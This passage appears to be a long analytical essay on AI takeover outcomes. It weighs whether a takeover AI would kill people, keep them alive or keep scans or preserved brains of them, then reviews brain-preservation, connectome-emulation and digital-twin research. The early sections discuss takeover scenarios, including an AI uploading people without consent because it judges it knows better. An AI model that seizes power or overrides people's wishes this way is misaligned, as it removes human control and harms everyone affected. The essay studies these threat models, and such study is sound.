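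Another critic on LessWrong expects much more polarised outcomes and puts expected deaths at around 89% if an AI takes over. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so an AI would either lose early or have to wipe them out. An AI strong enough to kill half of humanity would probably be strong enough to kill everyone, just as fatal airliner crashes often leave no survivors. This is a good reason to doubt intermediate death tolls if there is a war. It is less persuasive if an AI is so powerful that resistance makes no difference to it, since it would not need to kill anyone for safety.

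These numbers also depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as dead only if they didn't consent and wouldn't accept the upload even on reflection. So if an AI scanned all eight billion people and destroyed their bodies, his death toll could be anything from zero to eight billion, depending on how many consented or would come to accept it. He says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his figures, because he expects that AIs that spare people would mostly keep their bodies alive.

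The resources needed to keep humans alive may be a tiny fraction of an AI's total and still be enormous in absolute terms. If an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a galaxy. One critic of the *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would spend all their fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Another critic supposes that a kilogram of matter could carry out 10³⁵ operations a second. If an 80 kg person needs a hundred times their own weight to live in minimal comfort, keeping them alive uses matter that could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second.

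Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be. He thinks people have this willingness, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critics doubt that an AI would have it. This disagreement seems more important than the exact share, because an AI that put all matter to the use it valued most would spare nobody, even if sparing people took only a billionth or a trillionth of its resources.

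### Payment from strangers

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them if someone else would give it something in return. The simplest case is ordinary trade with aliens that its probes meet later.

Some researchers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, which happens between agents who never meet or communicate. Suppose two people in sealed rooms each have something the other wants protected. If each can predict the other well enough, each may protect what they have because they expect the other to do the same. The trade is called acausal because neither person causes the other to do anything. In a related idea, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere are choosing, so its own kindness suggests that they are being kind too.

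Humans who kept control of their own AI, perhaps in another branch of the universe, could simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave well. An AI that seemed to have won would have to consider whether it was in such a simulation. If it thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was, and that sparing people would then bring it a millionth of everything it hoped to gain, the expected reward would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ of that total. This is at least as large as Greenblatt's upper estimate of the share of resources needed to keep people alive.

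Soares has said that the evidence-based version looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it closely. Other sceptics think the humans who kept control may be too rare to offer much, or would have better uses for their resources. An AI might also understand all this only after it had killed everyone.

Greenblatt relies more on trade than on kindness. He later gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AI cared about distant trades and nobody offered more for something else. If both conditions held and the two chances were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or about 84%. But he agrees that the chances are linked, because if humans on reflection wouldn't bother to rescue other humans,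 an AI would be less likely to as well, so 84% is closer to a ceiling than a best guess.

Even a generous buyer might not want Ada alive. A collector, for example, might prefer an untouched scan from the day of the takeover to a community that had spent a million years in a shelter. Another participant in the discussion of the *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to Pascal's wager, where many possible gods might want different things. An AI that didn't yet know who its customers were would have a reason to keep whatever it could sell to the largest number of them. That might well be a scan, since the AI could use it to rebuild people later for any buyer who wanted them alive. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider about as bad as death.

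### Selling people's records to aliens

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In the most plausible story they know of in which people go on living, the AI sells humanity's records to aliens that its probes meet while spreading out to harvest the stars. They also joke about such a sale in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*

Soares told Greenblatt that he doubted such a specific story deserved a high probability, and that most versions of it would include a step most people would call death. The aliens might buy several copies of the same person, wait billions of years before running any of them, or distort a mind before running it. He thinks the ordinary idea of death becomes unreliable in these cases, and that the cases are too exotic to need mentioning in every warning about the basic danger. Christiano and Greenblatt had wanted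 people to stop speaking as though death were nearly certain.

The record would also have to last until the sale. If the AI met its first customer a billion years from now, the record would have an even chance of surviving until then only if the annual risk of losing it were about seven in ten billion. Copies in many star systems could make the risk that low, but only if the AI kept maintaining them for a sale that might never happen.

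Oliver Habryka, another participant in these debates, thought it mattered a good deal whether an AI would leave people a solar system or two to live in or keep only their brain scans. A participant replying to him argued that, for an AI with the whole reachable universe at its disposal, the difference in resources between keeping people alive and storing copies of them is practically zero. Any preference strong enough to make it save brain scans should therefore also be enough to make it keep people physically alive, especially if they strongly want it to.

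Greenblatt's comments in the discussion of his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* give this argument some support. He explains that the main drawback for the AI is delay, whether it keeps people alive, which requires building shelters and moving everyone into them, or uploads them, which requires rounding everyone up and scanning them before they die. He expects the two delays to be comparable. Once people are safe, he thinks even giving them a whole star would use less than 10⁻²⁰ of the galactic resources. A critic found it implausible that living people would take at most a thousand times more resources than records kept "on ice" and not run. The critic is surely right about upkeep, but that matters little if nearly all the loss comes from the delay at the start.

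Freezing or chemically fixing brains might be faster than scanning them or building shelters, and it would take few resources. That makes preserving brains a more plausible alternative to keeping people alive than scanning is. But an AI that had only just taken power might find that scanning took too many resources, and have to keep people alive until it could scan them. By then it might have finished building its collectors around the sun, and would gain little from the few atoms in people's bodies.

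Greenblatt thinks an AI that bothered to upload people would probably run some of the uploads, because running them takes so few resources. He agrees that uploading someone and never restarting them counts as a death. But although an AI that makes records only to sell them has a reason to keep them up to date, it has no reason to run them before it finds a buyer.

### Living people as a source of information

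Some writers think an AI would need living people for what it could learn from them. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* proposes publishing a message on the internet for any future AI to read, whatever its goals. The message is meant to persuade even an AI that only wanted paperclips to preserve human lives for practical reasons, and to act like a benevolent AI with a very small part of its resources.

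A defender of this approach on LessWrong gave a rough example in which a newly powerful AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation and a 10% chance that it will meet aliens. If the AI also thinks there is a 10% chance in each case that having preserved humans would make a difference, preserving them removes a risk of about 2% to its own survival. The same writer estimated that a space station with an apartment for everyone would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a billionth of the Earth's volume and a far smaller fraction than 2%. That is 125 cubic metres per person, about the size of a small flat, although a flat is mostly air and so contains much less material than that.

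*AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI that wants as much knowledge as possible would keep people so that it could go on observing them. It appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million repetitions of "01", but a random string has no program much shorter than itself. If a human life is similarly hard to compress, no compact model could capture it. For some processes, the only way to find out what they will do may be to let them run. The essay's example is snooker, in which predicting the ninth collision means taking account of the gravity of a person standing beside the table.

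The conclusion doesn't follow from people's complexity. If people are hard to compress, a good record of them has to be long, but it can still be complete. The snooker example is a better argument because it suggests that an AI couldn't use a record made today to predict what Ada would have done next year. But an AI could find out by running an upload of her or keeping her in a convincing artificial world.

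A curious AI might also not choose people as its subject. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argued that the same reasoning would have the AI turn people's atoms into computers for calculating pi, since the only way to learn more digits is to keep computing them. The essayist replied that people are more complex than pi and so more worth studying. The commenter answered that the most interesting things will be those someone designs to be interesting, while humans just happen to exist already. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that valued fascinating minds could almost certainly build better ones. Another reader granted that the AI would need real people to check its simulations against, but thought it could do without them once the simulations were accurate enough.

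*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* offers a more cautious version, in which an AI should keep people because it may later find a use for them, and destroying them would close off that option. One reader worried that an AI persuaded only by arguments like this might keep people alive without giving them lives worth living. A rejoinder to the *Appeal* admits that some of its arguments are good reasons to keep *some* humans, but nowhere near the present number. Arithmetic supports this. If an AI wanted examples of every trait found in at least one person in a million, a random sample of ten million people would miss any given one of these traits with a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. The other 99.9% of humanity would add almost nothing, and Ada would have about a one-in-800 chance of being in the sample.

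On LessWrong, a reply to the defender of Turchin's approach suggested that an AI would lose little by killing everyone if it kept their genomes and connectomes in "a few yotta bytes" of cold storage for later use. That size is about right for a map of only the connections between neurons and their strengths. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes. If a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and one byte records the strength of each, eight billion brains take 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10²³ bytes, or 0.8 yottabytes. Identifying each synapse's target among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, which fit in another five bytes per synapse, if the file groups synapses by the neuron they come from. That brings the total to 4.8 yottabytes. Genomes would add only about a hundred-thousandth of a yottabyte, even without compression.

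A storage estimate of about five yottabytes for eight billion people is far too low if the AI doesn't know which details matter, since the raw brain images would take up 2 × 10³¹ bytes, about four million times as much. To get down to yottabytes, the AI has to trace every connection, keep one number for its strength, and discard everything else in the images. Anything about a person that depended on the discarded details would be lost, and no one could check the file against that person afterwards. A cautious AI might therefore keep the images, preserve the brains themselves, or leave people alive until it understood brains better. Leaving people alive would give them some protection, but only until the AI finished its research.

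### When an AI would keep the living person

None of these writers states the AI's choice as a formula, but their disagreements fit one. Let *L* be the value the AI sees in people going on living, and *R* the value it sees in having records of them instead. Let *c*(*L*) and *c*(*R*) be what each would cost. An AI that is willing to pay for at least one of them will keep people alive only if

*L* − *R* > *c*(*L*) − *c*(*R*).

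For the AI to choose living people over their records, living people must be worth more to it by at least the extra resources needed to keep them alive. Greenblatt's rough estimates are a billionth of the AI's resources for living people and a trillionth for uploads, a difference of about 10⁻⁹. The values in this table are invented and are also fractions of the AI's resources.

| What the AI wants | *L* | *R* | *L* − *R* | What it does |
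|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with people | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps nothing |
| To give people what they want | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁶ | Keeps people alive |
| To sell humanity to collectors | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | Keeps records |
| To preserve people, whom it regards as patterns | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | Keeps records |

The AI in the last row would spend a thousand times the resources needed to keep everyone alive, if that were the only way to preserve them. It still chooses records, because it thinks they preserve the same people with fewer resources. Christiano's argument that keeping humans alive would take few resources is a strong reply to the claim that an AI that cared about people at all would still kill them to gain a billionth of its resources. But the small amount needed doesn't by itself protect people from an AI that cares about them and thinks a record would do just as well.

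The AI in the last row would use the records differently depending on which version of the pattern view it holds. If it agrees with Parfit that survival requires a later person, it would run uploads, because a file that nobody runs is worth almost nothing to it. If it agrees with Moravec's remark that people aren't dead until someone erases the last copy, it could leave all eight billion files in storage, without running them.

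An AI could hold the pattern view and still give weight to what people want. If Ada wants to keep her body, that raises *L* above *R* whatever the AI thinks about personal identity. Greenblatt expects respect for people's preferences to motivate much of the effort to keep them alive. His critic can imagine an AI that decides it knows better than Ada what she would want after a month's thought, and uploads her without waiting for her consent.

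By sheltering people instead of scanning them, the AI could also lose much less or much more than a billionth of what it could otherwise have. If scanning everyone takes about as long as sheltering them, the difference nearly disappears, and even slight respect for Ada's wishes would be enough for the AI to keep her alive. An AI in a close race might lose a sixth of everything by spending a month on shelters, and it might not stop to scan her either.

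## Experiments on recovering a person from a brain or from records

An AI that stored a person instead of keeping her alive would be relying on someone's ability to rebuild her later. Nobody has rebuilt a person, or any other mammal, from a stored record. Researchers have tested parts of the process separately: they have stopped and restarted activity in pieces of brain tissue, preserved whole animal brains well enough to trace the connections between neurons in samples, and built language models that predict how particular living people will answer a survey.

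### Memory in a brain that has stopped

The best evidence about human memory comes from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, a surgical procedure that stops the brain's electrical activity but leaves patients' long-term memories largely intact. Surgeons usually cool the patient to below 20 °C and may stop blood flow for half an hour. If the brain stored memories only as activity among its neurons, patients would wake up without them. The memories must be stored in something that outlasts this activity, and the obvious candidate is the physical arrangement of cells and molecules.

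McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, add the case of avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold and who recovered with their memories. They also argue that whatever stores a memory has to affect where electrical signals go in the brain. People can recall an old memory in less than a second, although this involves brain regions centimetres apart, and only electrical signals travelling through the brain's connections seem fast enough. The memory could be stored in the wiring itself, or in the channels and receptors along it, so they want preservation to keep a "biomolecule-annotated connectome", a wiring map that also shows which molecules sit where. Several of them belong to organisations that promote or carry out brain preservation, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the surgical evidence doesn't depend on them.

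Short-term memory probably would not survive. If the AI stopped Ada's brain while she was halfway through a sentence, she might wake up remembering her daughter's name but not how she meant to finish the sentence. That would be a small loss, since people with concussion often lose more.

The surgical patients were cold, but the molecules in their brains were still moving, whereas at −135 °C almost nothing moves. Evidence that memory can survive such a stop comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco (2015) exposed newly hatched worms to benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds. Worms exposed to a smell at this age respond to it differently as adults. At the next larval stage, the experimenters vitrified the worms, cooling them so that the water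 in their bodies turned to glass instead of ice. They then revived the worms, let them grow up, and found that they still moved in response to the smell as trained worms do.

This is the only one of these experiments in which an animal learned something, stopped completely, and then showed that it still remembered. But the worms' case differs greatly from Ada's. Laboratories routinely freeze and revive this species, and a response to one smell is a very simple memory. Each worm's memory also stayed in its own body throughout, so nobody had to find it, read it, or put it into anything else.

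### Fixing a brain and then vitrifying it

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation gives up on restarting the brain and aims to keep its structure for someone to read. The company 21st Century Medicine developed it and published it in 2015. In the original version, the procedure begins while the animal is alive but unconscious:

1. The operator connects a pump to the arteries that supply the brain.
2. The pump sends in glutaraldehyde, a fixative that bonds neighbouring proteins together within minutes and stops all metabolism.
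3. A detergent loosens the blood–brain barrier, which would otherwise keep out much of what comes next.
4. The operator slowly raises the concentration of ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, over several hours, as Fight Aging!'s *21st Century Medicine Wins the Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize* (2016) describes.
5. The brain goes into storage at −135 °C, where it becomes a glass.

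Fixation comes first because antifreeze chemicals draw water out of the brain, and an unfixed brain shrinks until its fibres are hard to tell apart. A fixed brain holds its shape better, so the operator can take more time. The inventor, who later founded the preservation company Nectome, explains this in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, offered a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain so that its connections would remain traceable for at least a century. It awarded the prize for a rabbit brain in 2016 and for a pig brain in 2018. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how its president, Kenneth Hayworth, watched the laboratory rewarm and cut up the pig brain, and saw no ice damage. He then took away stained slices and imaged one more or less randomly chosen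 spot in each of four of them. His instrument repeatedly shaved a thin layer off the sample with an ion beam and photographed the new surface with electrons, producing a three-dimensional image. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary connectomics samples, and the fibres appeared traceable. The worst flaws were "myelin figures", abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

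The eight image volumes that the foundation released total about 94,000 cubic micrometres, roughly a billionth of a pig's brain. Choosing the spots at random helps, but four spots are too few to rule out patchy damage. If a tenth of the brain had been unreadable, there would have been about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four spots missed it. Hayworth imaged several other regions and found the same quality, so large-scale failure seems unlikely. An AI that planned to destroy the original brains would need a much more thorough check, because a missed patch might include tissue that a person needs in order to speak.

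The hundred-year figure is also an inference. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* reports that the brain in the rabbit test came out of cold storage the day after it went in. The case for longer storage rests on physics, and it is strong provided the freezer keeps running, since chemical reactions nearly stop at that temperature.

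### What fixation destroys

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* calls a fixed brain "very, very dead" and rules out biological revival. It says the procedure is meant to let someone scan the brain later and run an emulation. McKenzie and colleagues think undoing the chemical bonds formed by fixation is far beyond present technology.

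Fixation also changes some of what a scanner would record. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared chemically fixed mouse brain with samples frozen rapidly under high pressure, a method thought to preserve the tissue's structure more accurately. The fixed tissue had less space between its cells and fewer docked vesicles, the packets of signalling chemical held ready for release at a synapse.

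| Part of the brain | Condition after aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation |
|---|---|
| Cell membranes and wiring | Apparently traceable in pig samples; no such demonstration for a whole human brain |
| Proteins | Mostly in place, though some may have changed shape |
| Fats | Mostly present, with some abnormal clumps |
| DNA and RNA | Mostly present, but stuck in place, so ordinary sequencing doesn't work |
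| Ions and other small molecules | Probably no longer where they were in life |
| Electrical activity and metabolism | Gone |

The small molecules may not matter much. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a temporary loss of blood flow can also disturb their distribution without erasing long-term memories. The vesicles are a bigger concern, because the number ready for release affects how strongly a synapse responds. If fixation reduced that number by the same known proportion at every synapse, engineers could correct for it when they ran Ada's file. If the reduction varied between synapses, they would have to guess the correction for each one.

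### How long after death a brain stays readable

Researchers can fix an animal's brain while its heart is still beating, but the law makes them wait until after death with people. Nectome's founder describes preserving the brain of a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease who had chosen an assisted death and donated his body to research. The procedure began about 90 minutes after he died. The fixative never reached some regions, and Hayworth judged that even the images from a region it had reached were not traceable.

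Nectome then looked at how long after the heart stops someone can start washing out the blood and still preserve the brain. The founder gives a limit of 12 minutes, based on experiments with rats. The company's 2026 preprint on pigs puts it at about 14, according to the abstract in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. The preprint reports traceable whole pig brains when the team started within that limit, but it has not yet been peer reviewed, and the company sells preservation.

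In another demonstration, an outside investor watched Nectome preserve a rat brain after a five-minute delay. The team kept half of the brain at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C for twelve hours. The investor chose the slices for imaging with a quantum random-number generator. After consulting several neuroscientists, he concluded that both halves were traceable and nearly identical in quality. This is evidence that fixed tissue can withstand a temporary freezer failure. His recommendation led to a $550,000 investment in the company.

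An AI that had taken power would not need to wait for anyone to die, so the limit matters most for people who had died before it could reach them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a structure that can no longer be traced is not necessarily lost. When a vesicle bursts or a membrane breaks up, its molecules stay nearby for some time, and future scanning might make it possible to infer the original structure from them. That may be right, and Merkle's criterion allows this kind of inference, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole circuit, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that researchers need to test it.

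More ordinary storage could also preserve whatever is left of a brain. Brain banks already hold tens of thousands of human brains in preservative fluid. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, tested a way to move such brains into a freezer by soaking them in antifreeze and sugar. They used three human brains that became available 46 to 117 hours after death. CT scans showed that the solution took about nine months to spread throughout them. The team checked the fine structure only in small pieces of dog brain. Ice damaged the white matter in the first attempt, but a slower procedure with more fixative avoided this. So freezing may add little damage if the soak is long enough, but it can't repair damage from the days before fixation.

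Cryonics organisations usually skip fixation, hoping that somebody might one day revive the same brain. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a 2026 study of one man whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died and then went three hours without circulation in the cold. Samples taken after the whole brain had received antifreeze spent four years in liquid nitrogen and came out badly shrunken but without obvious ice damage. An abstract posted by the Lifeboat Foundation reports that partly diluting the antifreeze restored the normal shape of some cells. This is encouraging about the cells, but it does not show that anyone could trace the connections between them.

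### Tissue that works again after vitrification

German, Akdaş and colleagues in Erlangen tested function as well as structure in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026). They began with slices of adult mouse brain, about a third of a millimetre thick, that included the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. They soaked the slices in increasingly concentrated antifreeze, up to 59%, and cooled them at about 130 °C per second. Slower cooling or weaker antifreeze would have allowed ice to form. The slices stayed glassy for up to a week before the team rewarmed them and washed out the chemicals.

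Neurons in the rewarmed slices fired, and signals crossed the synapses. The synapses also showed long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength after a burst of stimulation, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning. At one type of synapse, responses rose to 138% of their starting level in vitrified slices and to 158% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven vitrified and eight fresh slices, the test could easily have missed a real effect. At another type of synapse, the vitrified slices showed more potentiation than the fresh ones. Some cells had become harder to excite, and the tissue used less oxygen than normal.

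Whole brains were much harder to preserve than slices. The team pumped the chemicals through the blood vessels and vitrified each brain inside the skull. Raising the concentration gradually, which had worked for slices, shrank the brains to less than half their normal mass, and no synapse responded afterwards. Alternating full-strength antifreeze with a weaker fluid limited the shrinkage to about 30%. After one to eight days at −140 °C, about one brain in three gave usable tissue. In slices cut from those brains, long-term potentiation matched that in the controls. German and colleagues note that their figures may be best cases, since they could measure only the preparations that worked.

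Potentiation shows that these synapses could still undergo changes involved in learning, but not that they retained what the mouse had already learned. No mouse woke up, and none had learned a task that the team could test. The slices also deteriorated within 10 to 15 hours. The cooling method is already near its size limit because heat has to travel out through the tissue. German and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to large organs or to people preserved after death.

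Vrselja (2019) reports that a pump and a blood substitute, without freezing, restored circulation, metabolism and some synaptic activity in pig brains up to four hours after death. The brains showed none of the brain-wide electrical activity that goes with consciousness. This is compatible with Nectome's much shorter limit, because a brain can contain many working cells and still have damaged patches that nobody could trace.

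*Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, predicted that whole brains would pass tests of structure well before tests of function, and the mouse results haven't changed that order. But function matters more to anyone who thinks Ada is her brain. If engineers warmed her vitrified brain and it began to work, the same brain would have resumed, whereas a chemically fixed brain could only serve as a plan for making another one.

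### From a wiring map to a working model

The fruit fly is still the only animal with a complex brain for which researchers have both a complete brain map and a working model of the whole brain. About 90% of the model predictions that Shiu and his colleagues tested in living flies were correct. That is impressive for a model that gives every neuron the same electrical properties, but the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which flies do without being taught. A model can predict these behaviors correctly because it includes the wiring that all flies share. To show that a map preserves an individual, researchers would have to teach a fly something, map its brain, and show that a model built from the map reproduces what the fly learned.

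In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used another method to estimate properties that the wiring map leaves out. They built a network from the connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, then adjusted the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The simulated neurons behaved much like the real ones measured in 26 earlier studies. The method worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for. Nobody could fill in Ada's missing synapse strengths this way, because the only task that requires her particular memories is remembering her life. Training a network to do that would require a record of what she remembered, so the memories would come from that record rather than from the map of her brain.

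The largest result in mice covers one cubic millimetre of one brain, roughly 1/450 of the whole. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched film clips. The consortium then sliced and imaged the same tissue and found more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

In a companion paper, Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an AI model that predicts how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to new videos. They trained it on recordings of living neurons, without using the wiring map, so it is a simulation of that tissue, not an emulation. Ada's preserved brain could supply the wiring, but nobody could record its neurons responding to a video.

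### Whether anyone has read a memory

Nobody is known to have read a specific memory from a preserved brain. In 2024, McKenzie and colleagues treated this as a future task, and the preservation studies from 2026 did not attempt it. Neuroscientists still disagree about which molecules a memory depends on, so McKenzie and colleagues call present methods "experimental" preservation. They reserve "verifiable" for a procedure that demonstrably preserves a person's psychological properties, and no such procedure exists.

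In a simple test, one laboratory could teach some mice to fear a high tone and others to fear a low one, preserve and scan all the brains, and send the scans to a second laboratory without saying which tone each mouse had learned to fear. If the second laboratory sorted ten brains correctly, the chance of doing so by guessing would be 1 in 1,024. The result would show that the scans contained the memory and that someone could find it.

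But the second laboratory would have recovered only one bit per mouse, and it would have known in advance which two memories to look for. Nobody would have such a list for Ada. An AI could still rely on her file without reading any single memory, since running an accurate emulation might let her remember things herself. The AI would then need other evidence that the emulation was accurate, because a badly made one might report a childhood Ada never had.

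### Rebuilding people without their brains

Most people who have ever lived left no preserved brain. Alexey Turchin, who wrote the message asking future AIs to spare humanity, has also collected ways a powerful AI might bring such people back. In *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, he and Chernyakov define resurrection as rebuilding a personality from information, and arrange the methods roughly by how much technology each needs. The methods below don't start from a preserved brain.

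| Route | What it starts from | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect mind uploading | Writings, recordings and other traces | A powerful AI works it out |
| Sideloading | A computer model that the person helps to adjust while alive | The person's corrections, then an AI |
| Expectations of peers | What other people expect the person to be like | Their idea of the person |
| Random completion | Whatever data survives | A quantum random-number generator |
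| Simulating everyone possible | Nothing about the person | Running every possible human mind |
| New physics | The past itself, if anyone could observe it | Nothing, if it worked |

Chalmers calls indirect mind uploading "reconstructive uploading". Sideloading improves on it in one important way, because Ada is still alive to correct the model when it does something she wouldn't do. It should therefore imitate her better than a model built from her letters alone. But she can only correct the mistakes she notices, and a model that has learned to give answers she likes might gradually come to imitate the person she would like to be.

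If a single kilobyte about Ada is missing, the chance that random completion fills in all 8,000 bits correctly is 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Turchin and Chernyakov's answer to this depends on there being a great many parallel worlds. An AI here that guesses wrongly about Ada may happen to create someone who died in another world, while an AI in another world creates Ada. If AIs in all the worlds agreed, without communicating, to do this for one another, everyone might come back somewhere. Even if the parallel worlds exist, this would satisfy only people who think a matching pattern is enough to bring someone back. On Parfit's account, the woman in the other world would not be continuous with Ada, because nothing in Ada's life caused that woman to exist.

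How much has to survive depends on how much information makes up a person, and the estimates in the *Classification* differ by a factor of more than a billion. It suggests that the core of someone's identity might take up only several megabytes, that conscious memory amounts to about 2.5 gigabytes, and that a full connectome takes about 10⁷ gigabytes. Turchin and Chernyakov guess that the right amount lies between a gigabyte and a petabyte (a million gigabytes). As a standard of accuracy, they propose the amount a person typically forgets overnight, because nobody thinks people become someone else by sleeping. That is a sensible standard for a brain scan, but a reconstruction of Ada from her letters would fail it badly, because it would lack her first twenty years, which is far more than anyone forgets overnight.

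They recommend saving as much information of every kind as possible, since nobody knows which kind matters. An AI unsure about personal identity could use the same reasoning to keep Ada's diary, brain scan and frozen brain. It could also decide to keep Ada alive, because that would save more than all three.

### Predicting what a living person will say

Researchers can't ask dead people whether a reconstruction is accurate, so the best tests of imitation use living people. Most of these tests report a score called normalised accuracy, which divides the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Suppose Ada answers a survey twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80% of the questions. If a language model given an interview with her matches 68% of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. The division adjusts for the fact that a model shouldn't be expected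 to predict answers that Ada herself doesn't repeat.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They then gave a language model each person's full transcript and had it answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model's average normalised accuracy was 0.85 with the transcripts and 0.71 with only demographic details such as age, sex and race. With the transcripts, its normalised score was 0.80 for personality traits, measured by correlation, and 0.66 for games played with money.

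The demographic score, 0.71, is the one to compare with 0.85. If Ada repeats 80 answers out of 100, a model given little more than her demographic details could match about 57 of them, and the interview adds about 11. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, cutting it from about 6,500 words, or roughly 40 kilobytes, to about 8 kilobytes, the score fell only to 0.79. This is useful for making cheap survey predictions, but it counts against using the score to measure how much of a person the model has captured, because most of what the interviewees had said about their lives could be removed with little effect on the score.

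A score of 1 also doesn't mean a perfect copy. Suppose Ada answers yes to a question nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Two of her own answers agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A program that always answers yes matches her 90% of the time, so it scores 0.90 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.10, even though it never reproduces her occasional no.

Later studies used more data about each person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) asked over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions and built a "digital twin" of each person from the answers. The twins matched about 72% of the held-out answers. The people repeated about 82% of their own answers when asked again, so the twins' normalised accuracy was 0.88.

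Tianyi Peng and colleagues reported less favorable results in a 2025 follow-up, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They ran 19 preregistered studies on people from this panel and on their twins, including questions unlike any the twins had seen. The twins were about 75% accurate, but models given only demographic information did just as well. The average correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it modeled was about 0.2.

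Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often give the same answers. If 75 out of 100 people say yes to a question, a program that predicts yes for everyone is 75% accurate but can't identify who will say no. Correlation measures how well the predictions match the differences between people. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of that variation (0.2² = 0.04). The detailed personal data did raise the correlation, so the twins captured some of what distinguishes individuals, but only a small part.

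All of these tests concern attitudes, traits and choices. None tested whether a model could supply a memory missing from its data, which is where an imitation and an emulation should differ most. A better model might predict every answer Ada gives to a survey. That would show that her answers follow from the data the model has about her, but not that the model remembers the dog that bit her or has any conscious experience. The participants were also alive, and presumably none of them thought that an accurate model had transferred them into the computer.

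### Services that imitate the dead

Companies already sell chatbots that imitate dead people from their messages, recordings or relatives' descriptions. Research on these services is mostly about their effects on the bereaved. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots. Some had used them to simulate the person who had died, while others had wanted a listener, a friend or something like a therapist. The interviews suggest that chatbots can help people cope and can add to the support they get from others. But all ten had chosen to use chatbots, so the sample probably misses people who tried one and hated it, and it is too small to show how common either reaction is.

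Such interviews also can't show whether an imitation is accurate. Even a widow who knows her husband better than anyone supplied much of the chatbot's material herself, and she may forgive its mistakes because she wants to hear from him. If it produces a story she has never heard, she can't tell whether the story is true.

A fairer test would have to start before the person dies. Suppose Ada, who is terminally ill, answers a hundred questions about her past and seals the answers in an envelope. Half the questions are about things she has mentioned in her messages, and half are about things she had never written down before. After she dies, her husband asks the chatbot the same questions and compares its answers with hers. A good score on the first half would show that the chatbot had used her messages well. On the second half, the chatbot could do better than chance by guessing what was typical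 of women her age, so he would also need, for comparison, the score of a chatbot that had never read anything by Ada.

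## Tests of how current AI models value human lives

A chatbot that passed the envelope test would show that an AI can imitate Ada. Whether an AI would try to preserve her depends on how much it values her life relative to other things. Nobody can test a superintelligence for this, but researchers have tested existing language models, usually by having them choose between two outcomes thousands of times.

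### From forced choices to exchange rates

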